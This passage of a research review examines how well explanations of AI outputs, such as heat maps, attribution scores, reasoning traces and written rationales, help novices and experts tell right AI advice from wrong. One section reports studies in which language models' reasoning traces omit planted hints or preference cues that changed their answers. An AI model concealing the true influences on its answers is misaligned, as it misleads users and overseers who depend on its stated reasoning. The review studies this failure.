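Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately created such cases. In one, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding a cue to a clean image changed its prediction to the label paired with that cue more than 85% of the time,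 and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

Heat maps of images containing the cue could confirm the fault when the researchers knew about the cue and it was visible, as the tag and the stripes were. Maps were less effective for the blur. To imitate someone who doesn't know about the cue, the researchers compared maps from faulty and sound networks for images without the cue. None of the methods they tested could conclusively detect the fault this way. Maps also raised false alarms, because they could highlight the tag even when the network was not using it. In the paper's study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, participants who had not been warned about possible cues could not detect the fault with any of the explanations.

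*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues after all, and proposed another way to measure this. But even if the maps of faulty and sound networks differ measurably, a user normally has only one network and so has nothing to compare its maps with.

### What an attribution score does not imply

The failures so far might seem to call for a better method of attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a popular class of methods has limits that no refinement within the class can remove. The class includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method that shares out a prediction among the input's features. Both methods have two properties:

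- They are complete, which means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline.
- They are linear, which means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

These properties do not determine how a model's estimate would change if a feature changed. Suppose two models estimate the risk that a mole is malignant from its width alone. Both give 10% at the baseline width of 2 mm and 60% for a mole 6 mm wide. Completeness requires that width be assigned a score of 50 percentage points in both cases. But one model's estimate may be rising with width at 6 mm, while the other's peaks at 5 mm and then falls. Because the score is the same for both, it cannot show whether a slightly wider mole would get a higher or lower estimate.

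The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Any rule that infers a model's local behaviour from such scores alone will fail on some models, and in the worst case it does no better than random guessing. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who made the second inference, taking scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured result.

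The theorem assumes that the model can take many different shapes, as neural networks can, so it does not apply to a simple linear model. It is also a worst-case result, so the scores could still work well in practice, although Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average too, in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend the more direct method of changing the feature and running the model again to see what happens. This reliably shows how changing the feature affects the model's output, but not whether the model is right about the mole.

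*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model will therefore change from model to model, and one that stays the same must either be wrong about some models or leave the two features unordered.

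### Planting a hint in the question

A language model's reasoning trace seems easier to interpret than a heat map because it consists of ordinary sentences. Testing its faithfulness is difficult, however, because nobody has a list of the true causes of an answer to compare it with. The usual solution is to plant a cause. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
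2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these traces that do.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that models' answers shifted systematically towards a suggested option, or followed a pattern in the positions of the right answers in the examples, but the stated reasoning mentioned neither. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues then tested models specially trained to reason, which Turpin's were not, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the model's answer, the stated reasoning mentioned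 the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young found higher rates. Across 12 models with downloadable weights and 10,276 switched answers, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with their size. The kind of hint mattered more than size. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

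These percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and count acknowledgements. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, but used more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 traces raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hints from 53.9% to 97.3%. A single faithfulness rate therefore means little, but both counts found traces that omitted something that had changed the answer.

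A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces and none of the final answers referred to it. A user who reads only the answer and the reasons in it would usually see no sign that the hint had influenced it.

Assistants that can read a user's email or notes encounter cues in ordinary work that are similar to the artificial hints in exam questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions where a user's known preferences might sway the answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it, for instance from raw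 emails. Answers followed the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition.

Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than Young by requiring a trace to record the decision to tailor the answer, not just mention the cue. All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message cues and tool cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unacknowledged tailoring for seven models and widened it for four.

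### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network's answer, so a trace may omit the hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly.

Their evidence comes mainly from small models, for which the hint test labelled at least 80% of traces unfaithful. They replaced those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the supposedly unfaithful text had been affecting the result. They also removed the hint from the question but kept the traces that models had written after seeing it. These traces still raised the probability of the hinted answer, even though they did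 not mention the hint.

Generating more traces often produced one that mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model's chance of acknowledging it at least once rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts. With hints hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question, extra attempts made little difference for the small models. The language model used to judge whether traces mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated the two tests of whether the reasoning mattered, using traces that contained none of the hint's words.

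They make a good case that a trace can leave something out without being entirely false. This is more useful to a researcher studying how a model works than to a novice. If a bad hint influences the trace but isn't mentioned in it, the reader sees an argument for the wrong answer and no reason to doubt it.

### Right answers with wrong working

A trace can also contain invalid reasoning, whether or not it is faithful. If valid reasoning reliably accompanied right answers, a reader could check the reasoning to learn whether the answer was right. Software has difficulty checking the validity of reasoning in ordinary prose, so researchers have used artificial problems in which it can check every step.

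Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models on computer-generated arithmetic word problems whose worked solutions, or traces, were all valid. On problems with 15 operations, the most in the training data, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 31.6% on problems with 23 operations.

Just over half of those invalid traces had no fault that a reader could find in the trace alone. They were well formed and their arithmetic was correct, but a step used the wrong quantity from the problem. For example, a step might use the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of salivary glands per manatee, and still get the right total because both are 21.

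In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in mazes. Their models learned to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm, called a trace, before giving a path. On mazes as hard as those in training, 87.9% of correct paths had a valid trace, compared with 51.8% on the hardest mazes. After further training that rewarded only correct paths, one model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Another model's traces became slightly more valid.

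They also trained models on traces that belonged to other mazes. One such model solved 83.3% of mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the right traces and 10% for one trained without any. Puduppully and colleagues found no benefit from swapped traces in arithmetic, where models trained on them got 82% of problems right and models trained without traces got 88%. Valid traces did help a great deal on longer arithmetic problems, so the content of a trace can matter even when its validity does not show whether a particular answer is correct.

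The two teams share some members, and their models are tiny compared with commercial ones. Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating directly. Less exact evidence from larger models also shows answers that do not follow from their traces. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), researchers read 697 traces with wrong answers to a counting task. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning did not lead to the answer. Some contradicted it, and some endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began. A careful reader might notice such mismatches, but some commercial models show only a summary of a hidden trace.

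A solution with good working can also end in a wrong answer. *EngTrace* (2025) checks solutions to engineering problems against the intermediate results that a correct solution should reach. For some models, up to 25% of wrong answers followed derivations that had reached all of these results. A student who compared such a derivation with a textbook method would find all the expected steps.

The best evidence that traces are informative comes from competition mathematics. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of language models look for defects in the traces of Nemotron 3 Super, which correctly answered 80% of the problems from the 2026 AIME, an American school competition. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. For defects that invalidated the argument, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31. The panel may have done well partly because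 its members could solve some of the problems themselves, but the difference is large. Traces can evidently contain strong signs of error for a reader able to recognise them.

That ability is rare outside mathematics. For *EngTrace*, engineers marked the flawed steps in correct answers, and the benchmark's automated checks, which include a language model as judge, found only 36% of those steps. Tests like these can show that a trace contains a mistake and that a specialist can find it, but not whether a novice would.

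## Experiments that compare novices with experts

When novices and experts use the same AI system in experiments, novices usually follow its right answers about as often as experts do, but follow more of its wrong ones. Experts also follow many wrong answers, and sometimes reject right ones that a novice would have accepted.

Most of these experiments come from medicine, where the "novices" are students or junior doctors who know far more than laypeople. Few studies outside dermatology compare laypeople with specialists, though one about insects did. Some of the dermatology experiments also varied the explanation.

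### Trust in a classifier that is wrong half the time

For *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan recruited 116 people and analysed the answers of 111. About half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The rest were students, mostly in computing, who knew little or nothing about insects. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and spiders, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier.

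The classifier was fictional, and an entomologist on the team wrote its 40 labels, 19 right and 21 wrong, for an accuracy of 47.5%. She also made the heat maps by shading the parts of each photograph that she would look at to identify the animal. Even wrong labels therefore came with sensible-looking heat maps, as when a metalmark butterfly was labelled "brown argus butterfly". The false chest X-ray findings in Chapagai and colleagues' tests were similar, because the heat usually fell on the chest.

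Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. When the correct labels came first, the experienced participants started with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared, and 21 of these 28 people described that change in their own words. When the wrong labels came first, the experienced participants' trust started low and stayed fairly low, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Only eight of these 27 people reported a rise in trust. One noticed that the system had become much better but still distrusted it because its earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

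The novices' trust stayed high in both orders, and at the end they overestimated how often the system had been right. Nourani and colleagues call this over-reliance, but they measured trust rather than reliance, since participants never had to identify an insect or act on a label. Participants also rated their confidence in each label. Those ratings could have shown whether novices doubted the wrong labels more, but the paper reports only general trust and estimated accuracy.

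Even so, the novices probably missed most of the system's 21 consecutive errors, since they kept trusting it throughout. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution. The heat maps may have helped sustain that trust, but the experiment cannot show whether they did, because every participant saw them.

The experienced participants also judged the system poorly. Their estimates of its accuracy depended on which labels they saw first, even though everyone had seen the same 40 labels by the end. Their knowledge let them recognise errors, but they still gave too much weight to the early ones.

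### Right and wrong suggestions compared

Medical experiments come closer to measuring reliance, because participants have to give a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

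Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81.3% and 24.8%, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of each drop may therefore have occurred because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large the effect is.

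In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) first asked 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums without AI support. The choices were a normal ear, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order with invented AI probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

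Correct suggestions raised the students' accuracy from 69% to 83%, and that of doctors with at least 11 years' experience from 71% to 87%. Wrong suggestions lowered the students' accuracy from 35% to 17% and the experienced doctors' from 56% to 36%. The experienced doctors thus lost 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students, despite the claim in the paper's discussion that the most experienced doctors "were not misled". The students' loss was proportionally larger, because their accuracy halved.

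A third experiment, reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), used a real AI system that had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of 21 sets of arm and hand X-rays from a hospital. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged whether three of these sets showed an abnormality, first alone, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence. The AI gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

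When the AI was right, seeing the heat map and verdict raised accuracy by 13.0 percentage points among students and 14.7 among radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. Students reported changing their minds more often, after 32.7% of verdicts compared with 19.3% for radiographers, but their accuracy did not improve more when the AI was right.

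All three experiments can be used to compare how often people followed right and wrong suggestions. When a suggestion is right, everyone who answers correctly agrees with it. When it is wrong, everyone who follows it answers incorrectly, so the table uses the share of wrong answers as an upper limit on how often each group followed wrong suggestions. For the X-rays, which had only two possible answers, this limit is the exact figure.

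| Task and group | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed (at most) | Difference in points (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 80.2% | −0.5 |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 75.2% | 6.1 |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 54.5% | 27.8 |
| Eardrums: students | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| Eardrums: 11 or more years | 87% | 64% | 23 |
| X-rays: students | 57.3% | 50.6% | 6.7 |
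| X-rays: qualified radiographers | 65.2% | 35.7% | 29.5 |

In these experiments, novices followed slightly fewer of the AI's right suggestions than experts did, and probably many more of the wrong ones. This is evidence that novices were worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, because greater reliance on AI alone would have led them to follow more of both. However, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly in the X-ray experiment, where 43% of participants viewed the images on a phone.

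Some of this discrimination comes from people reaching the right answer before they see the AI's. In the X-ray experiment, the radiographers' first answers, given before they saw any AI verdict, matched the AI's right verdicts 19 points more often than its wrong ones. For students, the difference was 3 points. Most of the radiographers' advantage therefore came from reading the X-rays better themselves.

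The eardrum experiment shows more directly how people handled disagreement with the AI, though only for all 259 participants together. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right one in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right diagnosis in 174 of 322 cases (54%). These similar rates suggest that participants could not tell good advice from bad.

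The participants did much worse than the people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, who kept 80% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Part of the difference is probably because the three photographs with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, and people give up an answer more readily when they are unsure of it. Some of the changes also had nothing to do with the AI, since participants abandoned a right diagnosis 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with it.

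The largest contrast between novices and experts rests on very little data. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees real case notes about children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. For half the cases, software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision in none of four decisions (0%) and fully trained clinicians in four of six (66.67%).

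The software was wrong about two children. The notes for one of them included a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism, but the software suggested no autism. Both trainees who saw this suggestion decided wrongly, while three of the four who read the same notes without it decided correctly. If this difference is more than chance, the trainees followed the software against written evidence that took no expertise to understand.

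### Why novices follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation is that novices cannot see the errors. Nourani and colleagues suggest this for the insect experiment, adding that novices might behave like the experienced participants if they could judge whether a label was wrong. This explanation also fits the eardrum experiment, where students' answers on the three misleading photographs were right only 35% of the time before they saw the AI's advice.

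But inability to read the image cannot explain every case. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some of them. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings, as did very experienced readers. When they saw the AI's false alarms, the inexperienced readers gave that rating in only seven of 30 readings, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

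The two groups had done equally well on these scans, so something else must have made the inexperienced readers defer to the AI. They may have been less confident in their own reading, and they may also have known less about harmless features that resemble aneurysms, such as the small funnel-shaped widening at the start of an artery that caused one of the false alarms. With 30 readings per group, the exact match could be luck, but it is a reason not to equate knowledge with unaided skill.

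Another proposed mechanism is that novices have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. A dermatologist who has judged a mole harmless will notice the disagreement if the AI classifies it as malignant. The patient has no opinion of his own, so nothing prompts him to question the classification.

In the eardrum and X-ray experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the students still followed wrong suggestions. But people who are required to answer may not have a firm opinion. Participants rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 6 for the three eardrums with wrong suggestions, compared with 4.0 for the others. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's advice first, so they cannot show whether answering beforehand made anyone less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

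Novices may also assume that the machine is an expert. In the X-ray experiment, students rated their trust in AI at 4.1 out of 5 before they had seen any of its output, but radiographers gave almost the same rating, 3.9. After they had worked with the system, average trust fell to 3.5 among students and 3.0 among radiographers. As in the insect experiment, people with more knowledge lowered their trust more after seeing a poor system at work, although Rainey and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

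Two experiments with radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, show this kind of deference more directly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents gave reasons for changing their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing a grade were split fairly evenly among noticing something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. Noticing something they had missed is a good reason to change a grade, because a resident who looks again at an overlooked spot is using the AI to check the image. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

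The other experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, separated residents' grading of a breast image from their decision about how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but residents graded the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong grade with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. Specialists might also defer to the AI on management after grading an image correctly.

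### Experts who follow and experts who refuse

Very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half the mammograms correctly when Dratsch and colleagues gave them a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study with a similar result. Radiologists detected a median of 71% of cancers without misleading prompts, but only 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. They were also less likely to look directly at the cancer, and looked at it for less time.

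These radiologists could find many of the cancers, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the drop. They seem to have searched less carefully when the AI marked nothing, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator who missed events that the automated aid did not flag. Knowledge of AI does not reliably prevent such errors either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

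Experts can also trust algorithms too little. Logg and colleagues found that experts discounted good advice from algorithms more than lay people did, as summarised in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). If an AI is usually right, an expert who does this may make worse decisions than a novice, even if the expert catches more of the AI's errors.

The clinicians in the autism experiment may have had this problem. When the software's suggestion was right, those who had completed their training made the right decision in nine of 16 cases, compared with 11 of 16 for trainees. Leroy and colleagues describe the experienced clinicians' attitude as a productive scepticism that can become excessive. The difference is only two decisions, though, so the two groups may have used right suggestions equally well.

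Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found both kinds of mistake among 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The AI teammates' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

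None of these players was a novice, but some teams were much better than others. The strongest teams tended to keep wrong answers when an AI had the right one, and the weakest tended to give up right answers for wrong ones. Teams of middling skill had the best balance. The paper also reports that high-skill players' trust was better calibrated, with a gap of 8%, against 22% for low-skill players, but that a team's skill at the quiz did not predict its skill at using AI. With only nine teams, it is hard to say how these results fit together.

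The teams were very good overall at telling the AIs' right answers from their wrong ones. They missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and they gave up only 1.7% of their own right answers. The second figure understates how easily they were misled, because an AI often agreed with their right answer. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed, they gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time.

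An AI's agreement could also make teams stick to a wrong answer. In 31 cases, a team's first answer was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other had the right answer. The teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases. Gor and colleagues found that strong teams were especially likely to do this. This suggests that having a prior answer helps people notice when an AI disagrees, but also gives them a reason to favour whichever AI agrees with them.

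The quiz players could see which AI teammates answered correctly and choose teammates for later rounds. Over the tournament, their success at picking the right answer when the two AIs disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. They were learning each AI's track record, the kind of information that Chen and colleagues' theorems allow for. The novices in the insect experiment could not do this because they never learned which labels were wrong.

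### People who overrate themselves

Novices do not always trust a machine more than themselves. People who know little about a subject may not realise how little they know, and may reject advice they need. Psychologists call the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their performance the Dunning–Kruger effect.

Gaole He and colleagues studied how people's judgment of their own ability affects their reliance on AI. They gave 249 people difficult multiple-choice questions about the logic of short passages. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the real scores.

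People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people whose estimates were accurate. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate group. They were no better than that group at rejecting the AI's wrong answers. Their final accuracy was 45%, below the 67% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

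Overconfidence seems to have caused this under-reliance, but under-reliance may also have caused some of the overestimation. Participants were estimating how well they did on their final answers, which they gave after seeing the AI's advice. Those who rejected good advice for any reason would have scored lower, which made them more likely to overestimate their scores. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that overestimation and under-reliance go together than that one causes the other.

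In an earlier experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people who considered themselves very familiar with a game said they trusted an AI assistant more but relied on it less. So a novice's opinion of his own ability can matter as much as his opinion of the AI. The man with the mole probably knows he is not a dermatologist, but more people are likely to overrate themselves on subjects where everyone has opinions, such as whether a hotel review sounds genuine.

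Half the participants in the logic experiment also received a tutorial meant to correct their view of themselves and show them that the AI could be wrong. It consisted of four questions, two of which the AI answered incorrectly. After each question, participants saw the right answer and, if they had chosen a different one, read why their choice was wrong. They then answered six more questions with the AI's help.

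Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves then took the AI's right advice in 36% of their opportunities, up from 24%, and resisted its wrong advice in 52%, up from 29%. Neither change met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. People who had underestimated themselves got worse at both, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given them an illusion of superiority over the AI.

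Chance could produce much of the same pattern. People who underestimate their score have often just done unusually well, and people who overestimate it unusually badly, so both groups' scores would tend to move towards the average on the next six questions even without a tutorial. The before-and-after figures come only from people who took it. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. They attribute this to opposite effects that cancelled out, but a tutorial with little effect on anyone's reliance would have given the same result.

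## Experiments that add an explanation to a prediction

Lay people who see a written explanation beside an AI's prediction tend to follow the prediction more often, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers isolate the effect of an explanation by giving similar people the same kind of predictions and varying what appears beside them. Comparing novices with experts cannot isolate this effect, because most experiments that do so show everyone the same display. Results for specialists are less consistent. Explanations have made radiologists and dermatologists somewhat more accurate, but not primary care doctors.

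### Four displays for the same moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four displays on lay people, doctors and medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The 623 lay participants each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or nevi (ordinary, harmless moles). Half the photographs in the pool showed melanomas. Participants first studied a standard checklist for melanoma (asymmetry, irregular border, several colours, large diameter) and practised on two examples, so they knew a little more than someone with no training.

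The AI was an image classifier that the researchers had trained. They chose the photographs so that it was right about ten of each person's moles and wrong about two. That is an accuracy of 83.3%, close to its real performance. Each participant saw its predictions in one of four forms:

- the bare prediction with a confidence score
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three similar photographs
- a short text giving reasons for the prediction

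The similar photographs all carried the label that the classifier had predicted. A wrong "melanoma" therefore came with three pictures of melanomas.

The explanation came from a different model, GPT-4V, which was given the photograph and the classifier's label and instructed to explain the diagnosis to a lay person in bullet points and say nothing else. The explanation was purely an after-the-fact rationale, because GPT-4V had not made the diagnosis and had no information about how the classifier had reached it. When the label was wrong, the explanation still supported it.

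Some participants diagnosed each mole on their own before seeing the AI's output, and the others saw the output first. Only the first group gave unaided answers, so the before-and-after comparisons presumably come from that group.

### What lay people gained and lost

With the AI's help, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how much each display changed accuracy, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the first two columns of figures, gives the AI accuracy above which the display would do more good than harm.

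| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | AI accuracy needed to beat no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 62.9% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 60.9% |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61.2% |

There were only two possible answers, so higher accuracy when the AI was right means people accepted more of its right predictions, and lower accuracy when it was wrong means they accepted more of its wrong ones. The text increased acceptance of both right and wrong predictions the most.

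The last column hardly varies because the gains and losses grew by almost the same proportion. Compared with the bare prediction, the text multiplied the gain by 1.56 and the loss by 1.45. If an explanation had helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, it would have raised the gains without raising the losses, and people could have benefited from a much weaker AI.

In MIT's article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model hurt people more when it was wrong than it helped them when it was right. Part of the reason is that people who are usually right disagree with an AI more often when it is wrong. If people working alone were right about 70% of the moles, whether or not the AI was, they would disagree with it on 30 of every 100 moles it got right and 70 of every 100 it got wrong. A wrong prediction could therefore change their answer more than twice as often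 as a right one.

On that assumption, people who saw the text gave way to the AI in about 45% of disagreements when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. Those who saw only the prediction gave way in about 29% and 21%. Lay people would have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, and the text would have made them roughly one and a half times as likely to give way in either case. But the moles the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too. If so, there were fewer disagreements on those moles, and people gave way to wrong advice more readily than these figures suggest.

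### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether the text is better than the bare prediction depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be its accuracy. The text gives more correct decisions when

13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) > 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), so the text gives higher total accuracy when *p* is above about 57.5%. At that threshold, lay people would be about 1.3 points less accurate with either display than with no AI. By this measure, the text is better whenever the AI is good enough to be worth showing, which makes it hard to use total accuracy to argue against such explanations.

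The calculation assumes that the effects would stay the same at other levels of accuracy, but they probably would not. People who noticed that an AI was wrong 40% of the time might stop following it, with or without an explanation.

The differences behind it are also uncertain. The text's 4.8-point advantage when the AI was right could be due to chance (*p* = 0.183, where *p* now means the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays had the same effect). So could its 6.5-point disadvantage when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.108). Only the combination was statistically significant. The text widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions by 11.3 points (*p* = 0.032). Heat maps and similar photographs did not widen that gap significantly.

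Counting correct decisions also gives every mistake the same weight. At 83.3% accuracy, adding the text would produce about four more right decisions and 1.1 more wrong ones per 100 moles than showing the prediction alone. The text would be the worse display if the harm from each extra wrong decision were more than about 3.7 times the benefit from each extra right one.

Nearly all the benefit of the AI in this experiment came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Lay people mostly gained by raising fewer false alarms, but an extra wrong decision might be a missed melanoma.

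### Why the text persuaded people

The texts rarely described a feature that was absent, and more often cited a criterion that the mole only partly met. In one case, the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole that looks irregular, as a melanoma, and the text read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A participant who had just read the checklist could see that the mole was lopsided and take this as confirmation of the label.

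Three dermatologists rated how accurately each explanation described the photograph and how useful it was for diagnosis. When the AI was right and the explanation poor, lay people still gained about 11 points more from texts than from heat maps, and about 9 more than from similar photographs. When the AI was wrong and the explanation good, they lost 12 points more with texts than with heat maps. Dermatologists could therefore rate a text highly even though it supported a false diagnosis. These comparisons use small subsets of the data, and the dermatologists agreed with one another only moderately.

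When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence also matched their accuracy less well if they read texts than if they saw the other displays.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation persuades because it takes little effort to understand. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, whereas a written explanation already links what they can see to a conclusion. Mentioning an irregular border may also lead people to see an ambiguous edge as irregular. The experiment did not test these mechanisms.

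The study also tested only short, one-sided arguments from an early-2024 model. The researchers had told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have made its tone more confident. A text that expressed doubt or cited sources might have been less persuasive.

### Whether the doctors resisted the AI's errors

In the same project, 153 primary care doctors were much less affected by wrong predictions. MIT's article says that the doctors caught the AI's errors, and Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient, but the evidence is weaker than these descriptions suggest.

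The doctors had a harder task. They saw photographs that each showed one of 34 skin conditions, and for each they typed up to three diagnoses, starting with the most likely. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong AI predictions changed their accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. The lay people who read texts lost 21.1 points from a baseline of perhaps 70%, or about 30% of their right answers. At the same rate, the doctors would have lost about 3.5 points. The experiment could not reliably detect a loss of that size, because it had roughly 19 doctors for each combination of display and order, and each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions.

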